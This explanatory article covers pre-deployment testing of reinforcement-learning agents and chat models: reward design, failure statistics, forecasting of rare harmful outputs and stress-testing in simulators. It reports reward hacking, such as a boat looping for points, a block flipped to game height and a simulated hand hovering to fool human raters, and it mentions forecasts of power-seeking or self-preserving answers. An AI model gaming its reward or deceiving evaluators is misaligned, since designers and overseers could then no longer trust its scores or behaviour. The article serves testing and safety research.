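# Testing and simulating reinforcement-learning systems before deployment

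## What does it mean to test a reinforcement-learning agent before release?

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes an action, receives a score for the result, and adjusts slightly to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers use the method to train game players, robot controllers and driving systems, and more recently chat models and agents that operate software. Designers choose how to score results but leave the behaviour to training, so the agent may not behave as they intended. Testing before release helps developers find unintended behaviour while mistakes still do little harm. *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on automated testing of such agents, aims to find as many failures as possible while developers can still fix them.

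### A simulated driver

Suppose an agent drives a car in a racing simulator, a program that computes what would happen after each of the driver's actions without putting anything real at risk. Many times a second, the agent receives an observation (the car's speed, the distance to the track's edges, the curve ahead) and picks an action (steering, throttle, brake). The rule it uses to pick actions is called its policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

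After every action the simulator returns a reward. In *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) the main part of the reward is the ground gained since the last step:

r(t) = s(t) − s(t−1)

Here s(t) is the distance the car has covered along the track's centre line by step t. Designers often add bonuses and penalties. In *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025), the driver gains 100 points for reaching the finish and loses 10 for leaving the track, turning back or damaging the car. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end point. It ends when the car finishes or, in *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist* (2016), when the car leaves the track or gets stuck. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, and the training algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return.

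Lap time is difficult to use as a reward because it arrives only once per lap, after a long string of actions, and it is hard to work out which of them deserve credit. Designers can reward progress along the track instead, but progress is a stand-in for what they want, and the choice of stand-in matters a good deal. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies trained on progress alone did not brake and ground along the walls through sharp curves. When the team added a fixed penalty for touching a wall, the agent either ignored it or braked to a standstill to avoid contact, depending on the size of the penalty. Making the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed solved the problem. With that reward, and after an average of about 946,000 simulated kilometres, the policy beat the fastest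 of more than 50,000 human players.

### Chat models and tool-using agents

The same loop can train a language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's engineers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate those responses according to several reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The policy is the language model itself, and in the simplest case an episode is one prompt and one response. Some ratings come from people. Others come from an automatic grader, which may be a second model trained to predict human ratings or a program that checks the answer to a sum. OpenAI's signals are meant to measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

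An episode is longer for an agent that uses tools. The agent may run hundreds of commands, edit files and look things up before it stops, and the reward may depend only on whether the task succeeded, for example whether a program the agent repaired passes its tests.

A chat model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, then to imitate good answers, and only then is trained by reinforcement learning. A fault in its behaviour may come from any of these steps. The racing driver learns by reinforcement learning from the start, so the reward and the simulator are the obvious places to look for a fault.

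### Why a fixed test set is not enough

The standard way to test a machine-learning system is to hold some data back from training. For example, testers give a program that reads X-rays a thousand images it has never seen and measure the share it gets right. The program's answer to one image doesn't affect the next image, but a driving policy's actions affect what it sees next. If the car drifts left, the camera then shows the road from further left, and the policy has to cope with that.

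Most of the evidence on how much this matters comes from imitation learning, in which a model copies an expert's actions and receives no reward. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained a range of such models in an urban driving simulator and compared each model's error on recorded driving with its success at reaching destinations. Two models with identical error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that across the 45 models in that experiment, the correlation between mean squared error and success rate was 0.39, so error accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in success. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), the model with fewer errors on 10,000 recorded examples was by far the worse driver.

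Newer driving models still do worse in simulation than on recorded data. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. On a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a recorded moment, four models succeeded in 86 to 95 percent of the turns. When the same models controlled the car through reconstructed scenes in three simulators, they passed between 9 and 68 percent, even though the rule for passing was laxer. The simulators used different turns, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but a replay of the recorded human drive passed 88 to 100 percent of the simulated turns. Small errors cause these failures. For the three models on which the team tried it, turning the car by four degrees at the junction entry, toward the model's weaker side, made the model fail a fifth to a third of the turns that it otherwise passed. A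 recorded test set contains no such errors, because every frame lies on or near the path that a human driver took. AutoVLA, whose makers had also tuned it with reinforcement learning on recorded situations, passed only 13 to 42 percent of the simulated turns, depending on the simulator.

A policy that learns by reinforcement inside a simulator has the advantage of practising in the situations its own errors lead to. This does more to improve the policy than to simplify testing, because each new policy still reaches different situations, and test cases that exposed failures in one policy may expose none in the next. Most methods for testing these policies produce cases tailored to a single policy, with unclear relevance to others. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to solve this problem.

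Training can also exploit a flawed score, because the algorithm tries a vast number of behaviours and keeps whatever scores well, whether or not the designer intended it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent raised that face by flipping the block upside down instead of stacking it. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so the poorer one may end up closer to what the designer intended. If they are right, a weak agent's good behaviour in tests is poor evidence that a stronger agent trained on the same reward will behave well.

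### The boat-racing agent

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known loophole of this kind. The company used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that an agent that scored well would also finish the race.

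The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players without needing to complete the course.

This failure was easy to find because anyone who watched an episode could see it, and it harmed nobody because it happened in a game. But OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, and the agent scored better than a human on it. Testers cannot discover that a reward is wrong by measuring only that reward. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true objective separately from any extra rewards that hint at how to achieve it, and reporting both totals. They found such hints mixed into the reward in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed on reinforcement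 learning for driving. One paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

### What testers look for

The boat's failure is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward signal in a way the designers did not intend. Reward hacking is not always so easy to see. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might simply close its eyes. Having people judge the behaviour does not always prevent reward hacking either. Krakovna and colleagues recount a real experiment in which people's judgements supplied the reward for grasping an object, and the simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to hold it.

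Testers also look for failure in unfamiliar situations. The deployment distribution is the range of situations an agent meets in production (the setting where it serves real users or controls real equipment) and how often each occurs. It can differ from what the agent met in training. For example, the cleaning robot may have learned on factory floors to use harsh chemicals that do damage in an office. Amodei and colleagues worry most about errors made with high confidence, because then nothing prompts a human to step in. Testers can look for failures by deliberately changing the conditions. Fuchs and colleagues tested their fastest racing policy, without retraining it, with a different car, a different track, altered tyre friction, noisy observations and delayed reactions.

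Rare catastrophic failures are harder to catch because an agent can do well in nearly every episode and terribly in a few. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 randomly chosen episodes would most likely have seen no falls, and the falls would barely have affected the average score.

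An agent can also do harm while exploring. To learn, it must try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and a single bad one may do damage. The cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The danger arises during training and trials, well before release.

### The case for exploring in simulation

Common exploration methods sometimes pick an action at random, or treat untried actions optimistically. Amodei and colleagues observe that neither method includes a way to avoid danger. A bad action in a video game may lose a few points, but one by a robot helicopter may fly it into the ground. Engineers can hand-code an override, such as making the helicopter climb whenever it flies too low. Amodei and colleagues think this works as long as only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They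 doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid. A human could be asked to approve each risky action, but the agent may need to try too many actions too quickly for a person to review them.

They therefore argue for simulation, because the more an agent explores in a simulator, the fewer chances it has to cause a catastrophe in the world. Training in simulators was already common in 2016, especially for robots, so better methods would fit into existing practice. But they caution that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, because a simulator cannot capture many complex situations perfectly. They suggest that an agent might learn in simulation to recognize danger, then explore more conservatively in the real world.

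Besides the simulation gap (the difference between what a simulator predicts and what happens in the world), Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, raises two worries that a better simulator would not remove. The first is that designers want a system to keep learning after release, so it will keep trying things among real people. The second is that they lose control over what it learns from. His example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned racist language from its users, though that case is about learning from the public and not about reinforcement learning in particular. A developer can avoid both problems by freezing the policy at release, but then the agent cannot learn from its mistakes until the next version.

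Exploration can also be dangerous when an agent doesn't control a physical machine. In August 2026 OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training of its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to harden its research environments, attack them to find weak points, and extend its monitoring. Its reason was that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

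### From simulator to wider release

Developers usually move an agent through some or all of the following stages:

- Simulator: the agent acts in a computed world, where its mistakes touch nothing real.
- Sandbox: the agent runs real software in a closed-off computing environment that should keep it from reaching outside systems.
- Limited trial: a small number of users, vehicles or sites work with the real system under close watch.
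- Wider release: the developer extends the system step by step to more users, places or powers, with a check at each step.

Some systems skip one or more of these stages. A walking robot may go straight from the simulator to a fenced-off floor. In 2025, OpenAI checked ordinary chat updates with sets of test questions, hands-on sessions with experts and safety evaluations, then compared the new version with the old on a small share of users.

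The stages are ordered by how much harm a mistake could do, and the later ones exist because the earlier ones miss things. The boat's circling was visible in the simulator, but a situation that nobody thought to simulate can turn up only later, and a small trial may be too short to include a rare failure. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026): "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The company had paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured.

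## How many trials does it take to show that a failure is rare?

A short series of trials can miss a rare failure, so a record with no failures is stronger evidence that failures are rare when it covers more trials. A short calculation shows how strong that evidence is. It uses only the number of trials and the number of failures, so it applies to any policy, whether or not reinforcement learning produced it.

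### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the failure probability, meaning the chance that one episode or one response from the deployment distribution ends in the failure of interest. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials are all clean with probability

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a tester wants evidence that p is below some limit L. If p were L or higher, n clean trials in a row would have a probability of at most (1 − L)^n. The tester chooses n to make this 5 percent:

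(1 − L)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − L) ≈ 3 / L

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small L, ln(1 − L) is about −L. It therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials to show with 95 percent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 trials. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Showing with the same confidence that a new version falls less often would take about 330,000 clean episodes. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

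"95 percent confidence" describes the test, not the system. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would still pass one time in 20. If a developer tests 20 such systems, one will pass on average, and releasing it would be a mistake.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies an exact version of the bound to language models that solve maths problems built from templates. Where a model made no errors within the testing budget, the paper puts its failure probability between zero and 5.3 in a million, and the upper end would stay above zero however many trials the model passed.

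### A million clean conversations

Suppose a chat model does something harmful once in 10 million conversations, and its developer tests it on one million. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10 percent, so the test will probably be clean. The expected number of failures in use is the number of conversations multiplied by the failure probability, a conversion that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends for comparing models. At 100 million conversations a day, this model would fail about ten times a day.

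The developer knows even less than this suggests, because a million clean conversations show only that the rate is below about 3 in a million. That leaves room for 300 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million clean conversations, which is more than most developers could test but only about seven hours of this service's traffic. (The same arithmetic limits what a developer can detect by replaying past conversations with a new model.)

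### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the deployment distribution, and that testers recognise every failure. When one of these assumptions is wrong, the system usually looks safer than it is.

It is easy to run language-model trials that aren't independent, because testers can quickly sample many responses to the same prompt. The prompt stress-testing paper collected 9,000 responses from each model, but used only 90 prompts. Those responses are enough to measure how often a model fails on those prompts, but they are much weaker evidence about other prompts than one response to each of 9,000 different prompts would be.

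The second assumption fails if, for example, a developer tests only in English but a third of users write in other languages, and testing more English conversations will not fix this.

If an automatic grader catches only half of all failures, the recorded rate is half the true rate, and n trials with no recorded failures support an upper limit on the true rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In the stress-testing paper, the ratio of one model's failure rate to another's changed with the definition, because broader definitions also counted outputs such as gibberish.

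### Driving to a safety record

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, is the best-known use of the bound. It is a study of whether developers could show by test-driving alone that autonomous vehicles are safe. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the vehicles would have to drive without a death, which is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

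This is the minimum. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would be involved in about three deaths over that distance and would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. Even a car ten times safer would fail about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also worked out how far a fleet must drive when some failures do occur:

| Goal, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
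|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20 percent better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80 percent chance that the test detects the improvement if it is real. If the cars are only 5 percent better than people, the distance needed to show the improvement in deaths rises to 215 billion miles. The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes, and has fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and will need other methods, including simulation and pilot studies. They expect some uncertainty to remain at release even with these methods.

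Ten years later, one fleet has come close to the first figure, 275 million miles. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from 220.6 million through March. At that pace, the fleet would have passed 275 million in July.

Driving more than 275 million miles is not enough on its own, because those miles must include no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo counts deaths among crashes with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately, explaining that it has not yet driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths alone. It also advises against comparing its cars with the national average, because crash rates vary so much by location. Its own comparison covers surface streets in the cities where it operates, which get little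 snow, so it provides no evidence about driving in snow.

For more common crashes, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Detecting a difference that large takes far fewer miles than detecting the 20 percent improvement in the table. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that outsiders can check. The analysis measures the whole driving system and does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The results confirm Waymo's decision to release the system, but Waymo had to make that decision on other evidence because it collected these miles by operating without drivers.

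### Which miles still count after an update?

The bound treats p as one fixed number, but a software update can change it, so miles driven without a failure strictly count only for the version that drove them. Waymo has said it drives over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a new version starting from zero would need about 16 months to reach 275 million miles, and a developer that updated its software more often than that would never complete the test for any version.

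Discarding all the miles driven before an update seems too strict if engineers only corrected the map of one street, but keeping them all is too generous if they retrained the driving policy. Retraining adjusts weights that a neural network uses in many situations, so a fix for one kind of junction may change how the car behaves at another. To keep counting the old miles, engineers must argue that the update could not have affected the driving in question, and the mileage alone cannot support that argument. A developer also cannot fix the cause of a crash, remove the crash from the record and keep all the clean miles from before it. The same problem arises whenever a chat model undergoes further reinforcement learning.

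Waymo pools the miles from all its releases when it compares itself with human drivers, because splitting them would leave less statistical power for each. It notes that recent driving makes up a larger share of the total than older driving. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected crash rates so far. Waymo acknowledges that the safety of the next release is a different question, and it checks each candidate release against separate acceptance criteria.

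### Extrapolating from near misses

Testers can get more from a limited number of trials by searching for failures deliberately, by testing dangerous cases more often and correcting for it afterwards, or by recording how close each trial came to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the last method to chat models. Because these models choose their words partly at random, a query that the model refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. A query's elicitation probability, written q here, is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with q = 1/10,000 will almost always look harmless in a single trial, but it is much closer to failure than one with q = 1/1,000,000,000.

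The method looks at how the highest values of q grow with the number of queries. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest value estimates the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest estimates the level that one in 100 reaches. To extend the trend, Jones and colleagues convert each q to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln q)

which rises as q rises. They then assume that among the highest scores, the share S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

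ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores by least squares. Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should reach:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Because a is negative, this score rises with n. When q is written as a power of 10, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent by the same fraction. Suppose the one-in-100 query has q = 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 query has q = 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10^−2.7, or 0.2 percent, for the one-in-10,000 query and about 10^−1.8, or 1.7 percent, for the one-in-100,000 query.

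The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a straight tail on this scale. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect the Gumbel shape, but the main evidence for it is how well the forecasts perform.

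In their main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for dangerous information about each of 19 chemical and biological substances. The team used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, but did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities.

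The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so the other forecasts must have been far off. For most errors, the forecast and the true value were both tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight line. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

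In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. When no test query had an elicitation probability above one half but some later query did, the method predicted the crossing 75 percent of the time. The team also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under different developer instructions. The average error was only 0.05, but the questions were multiple choice, and a model may behave differently when it can act freely.

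### Does the tail keep its shape?

*Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary by Anthropic, where most of the team worked, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above it don't reveal the drop. The method could miss an abrupt change in the same way.

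Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to 100 million conversations a day is a 100,000-fold increase. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, although real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from a related method, but its deployment set was only a little over twice the size of its test set, and both came from a random split of one collection.

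Forecasts can be much less accurate on other data. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one case, which they chose for its large error, extrapolating from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a forecast about 60 times too low.

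They explain that for the forecast to hold, the line must stay straight all the way to deployment scale, and the test must include the kinds of prompt that will score highest in use. If one prompt in 100 million is especially dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the other prompts. A better forecasting method won't help if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

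Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model further to make the forecast more accurate. They tried this on a reinforcement-learning agent that had to cross a grid with rare traps, and the squared forecast error fell by a factor of 14. Training the agent only for a higher return reduced the error by a similar factor.

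## How do testers search a simulator for rare failures?

Random trials mostly cover situations that the agent handles well. In a simulator, testers can choose where each episode starts, and often what happens during it, so they can concentrate on the situations most likely to cause failures. Those situations are hard to identify when the agent is reliable, because testers have almost no failures to learn from.

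### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind got around this by using failures that had already happened during training. They studied two agents trained by reinforcement learning. One was the standing humanoid, whose episodes began from different poses. The other drove a car alone around a racing track. Its starting condition was a set of 12 numbers that described the track's shape, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure.

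The humanoid trained for roughly 300,000 episodes. Running the final version for another 300,000 would produce about three falls, too few to teach a neural network which poses are dangerous. Earlier versions fell much more often, so the team trained a predictor on the existing records of those episodes. It estimates the chance of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training, and the amount of random noise in the humanoid's actions. The team left out records from the beginning of training, when the humanoid failed very frequently.

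The search then repeats three steps until the agent fails:

1. Draw a batch of starting conditions at random (10,000 poses or 1,000 tracks).
2. Use the predictor to score every one, and pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
3. Run the final agent from that starting condition.

This saves time because scoring a pose takes far less computation than simulating an episode. The team tried it on five agents of each kind. For the median humanoid, finding a fall took an average of 110,000 random episodes, compared with 33 directed ones. For the median driver, finding a failure took 1,000 random episodes, compared with 5 directed ones. The directed humanoid search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, instead of 77 hours.

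A simpler method is to rerun the final agent from every starting condition that caused a failure in training. This took about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid. One humanoid no longer fell from any of its old starting poses but could still fall from others. An agent can learn to handle the cases it practised and still have the underlying weakness.

In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) improved the search step. Their tool, Indago, also trains a predictor on successes and failures from the agent's training, and uses it as a surrogate (a faster stand-in) for running the agent. Indago takes one starting condition and changes it repeatedly to raise the predicted chance of failure, instead of scoring a large random batch. At each step, it changes the details that most influence the prediction. In a parking task, for example,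 it can change the car's position and heading, the target space and the spaces that other cars occupy. It cannot put a parked car in the target space, because no agent could then succeed.

Across parking, humanoid and driving tasks, Indago found 50 percent more failures than the method of Uesato and colleagues. The failures were also 78 percent more diverse on average, by a measure based on grouping similar cases. Diversity matters because many versions of the same crash may have one cause, in which case developers learn little from the repeats.

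### Correcting for the choice of hard cases

A directed search shows that an agent can fail, but not how often it will fail in use, because the tester has deliberately chosen hard cases. Importance weighting corrects for this. Let d(x) be the frequency of situation x in the deployment distribution, and s(x) the frequency with which the tester samples it. In test number i, let cᵢ be 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not. After n tests, the estimate of the failure probability p is

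p̂ = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × d(xᵢ) / s(xᵢ)

The tester weights each failure by d/s, so a failure in a situation sampled 50 times as often as it would occur in deployment counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

To see why this works, let f(x) be the chance that the agent fails in situation x. The expected contribution of one test is

Σ s(x) × f(x) × d(x) / s(x) = Σ d(x) × f(x) = p

where the sums run over all situations. The sampling frequency s(x) cancels out, leaving the failure probability in deployment. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals the true value. This holds for any choice of s(x), as long as the tester gives some chance to every situation in which the agent can fail.

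Suppose hard situations make up 1 percent of cases and the agent fails in one in 1,000 of them, but never in easy situations. The true failure probability is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, so 10,000 random tests would produce 0.1 failures on average. If the tester instead makes half the tests hard, each failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. The 5,000 hard tests produce about five failures, and the estimate is

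5 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000 again. Random testing would need 500,000 tests to produce five failures. The estimate is still rough, because chance could easily make the number of failures three or seven instead of five.

An unbiased estimate can also be too low most of the time. Suppose easy situations do cause failures, but only once in 100,000. Because they make up 99 percent of cases, they double the true failure probability to about 2 in 100,000. The 5,000 easy tests have only a 5 percent chance of including one of these failures, so the tester will usually report about 1 in 100,000, half the true value. When an easy failure occurs, it has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 and adds about 20 in 100,000 to the estimate, which makes the average over many repetitions correct.

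Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when s(x) is proportional to d(x) × √f(x). If two situations are equally common but the agent is 100 times as likely to fail in the first, the tester should sample the first ten times as often. The true f(x) is unknown, so they use the predictor's value. They draw a starting condition from the deployment distribution, keep it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, and otherwise draw again.

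The researchers then counted the episodes needed for a 95 percent chance of an estimate within a factor of three of the true value. The humanoid needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000, a 34-fold reduction, and the driver needed 750 instead of 11,000, a 14-fold reduction. These gains are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate must cover every dangerous kind of pose rather than just one.

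Even so, a better estimate can change which agent a developer releases. The team compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing produced no failures for 36 of them, so it gave no basis for choosing among those. The weighted method identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one a developer would expect to get from random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so simply choosing the last version would not have been safe.

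### Adaptive stress testing and aircraft collisions

A humanoid's starting pose may determine whether it falls, but many failures depend on what happens during the episode. Two aircraft may start on safe courses and come dangerously close only because one pilot turns at the wrong moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for such sequences of events using a second learner, which controls the environment and is trained to make the system under test fail.

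Testers used reinforcement learning to search a simulator for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, software that monitors nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when a collision threatens. The software itself was a fixed program, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older system called TCAS. Testers cannot freely explore near-collisions in real flights. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that developmental flight tests cover only a few scripted encounters in which the aircraft can always stay safely apart.

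The learner influenced how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. Its reward had three parts:

- At every step, it received the logarithm of the probability of the pilots' manoeuvres, according to a statistical model of real air traffic.
- If the encounter ended in a near mid-air collision, it received a bonus. This meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.
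- If there was no near-collision, it received a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft.

The penalty lets the learner distinguish which of two safe encounters came closer to failure. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the learner prefers likely failures to unlikely ones. If the bonus is large enough, the most probable path that ends in a near-collision earns the highest total reward. Without this preference, the search would return many failures that nobody could prevent. In a driving test, for example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment.

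The software did not expose its internal state, so at each step the learner chose a seed, the number that sets the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds recreated the same encounter, which let the learner return to a promising moment and try different continuations. It spent more time on the continuations that had earned high rewards.

The team searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near-collisions in 18. Random sampling found none in these encounters with the same computing time. In 100 three-aircraft encounters, the team found 25. The team chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst outcome, so the 18 percent is not a failure rate. In an evaluation of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000.

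The failures helped the developers see what had gone wrong. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond to the first instruction. An instruction to climb could then send the lower aircraft toward the one above it. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting messages about which should climb and which should descend, so all three held the same vertical speed as they closed in on each other. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

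Other failures involved a pilot suddenly accelerating toward another aircraft. Earlier warnings could prevent some of these but would also produce more unnecessary alerts. The simulator left out the traffic alerts that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft before they receive an instruction, so these cases are probably even rarer than it predicted.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel, rewarding the learner when one system failed and the other did not. Starting from 2,700 encounters and keeping the ten highest-scoring paths for each, they found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. Testers can use the same method to compare a new version of a policy with the old one and look for failures that the update introduced.

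The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues report that their results contributed to the case for certification. Their searches could not prove that the remaining encounters were safe, because when the learner finds no near-collision from a starting position, it may have missed one.

### Training traffic to test a car

Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures but does not estimate how often failures occur overall. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined a learning adversary with importance weighting to do both. They trained simulated traffic to test a self-driving car. The surrounding vehicles usually follow patterns learned from human driving, but at selected moments one may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car.

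The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its moves. If human drivers would cut in at a certain moment with probability 0.001 and the test traffic does so with probability 0.1, that move has a weight of 0.01. Over hundreds of steps, multiplying such weights could make episode weights so uneven that the estimate becomes useless. Testers avoid this by having the traffic follow the same probabilities as human drivers at most steps, which gives those moves a weight of 1.

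Ordinary reinforcement learning had trouble training this traffic because few moments affect whether a crash happens. The team's method, dense reinforcement learning, removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins the rest together. In one experiment, it discarded 99.3 percent of time steps. Traffic trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while traffic trained on all the data made no progress.

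Causing more crashes does not necessarily make a better test. The team instead designed the reward to make the final estimate vary as little as possible. An episode without a crash earns zero, and one with a crash earns

r = −w × w′

where w is the episode's weight under the traffic policy being learned and w′ is its weight under the policy that generated the training episode. The penalty is largest for crashes that the test traffic produces too rarely compared with natural traffic, so the learner makes those crashes more common. When the team let the policy being learned generate its own training episodes, it caused more and more crashes, but the resulting test underestimated the car's true crash rate. They solved this by using a fixed policy to generate the episodes.

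On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.3 percent of tests with the trained traffic, compared with about 1.6 in 10 million with natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rates and the mix of crash types agreed. Reaching a 30 percent margin of error took about 91,000 tests with the trained traffic instead of 190 million with natural traffic, a 2,100-fold reduction. The trained traffic also worked for a second driving model without being retrained, and testing was about 1,000 times faster than with natural traffic.

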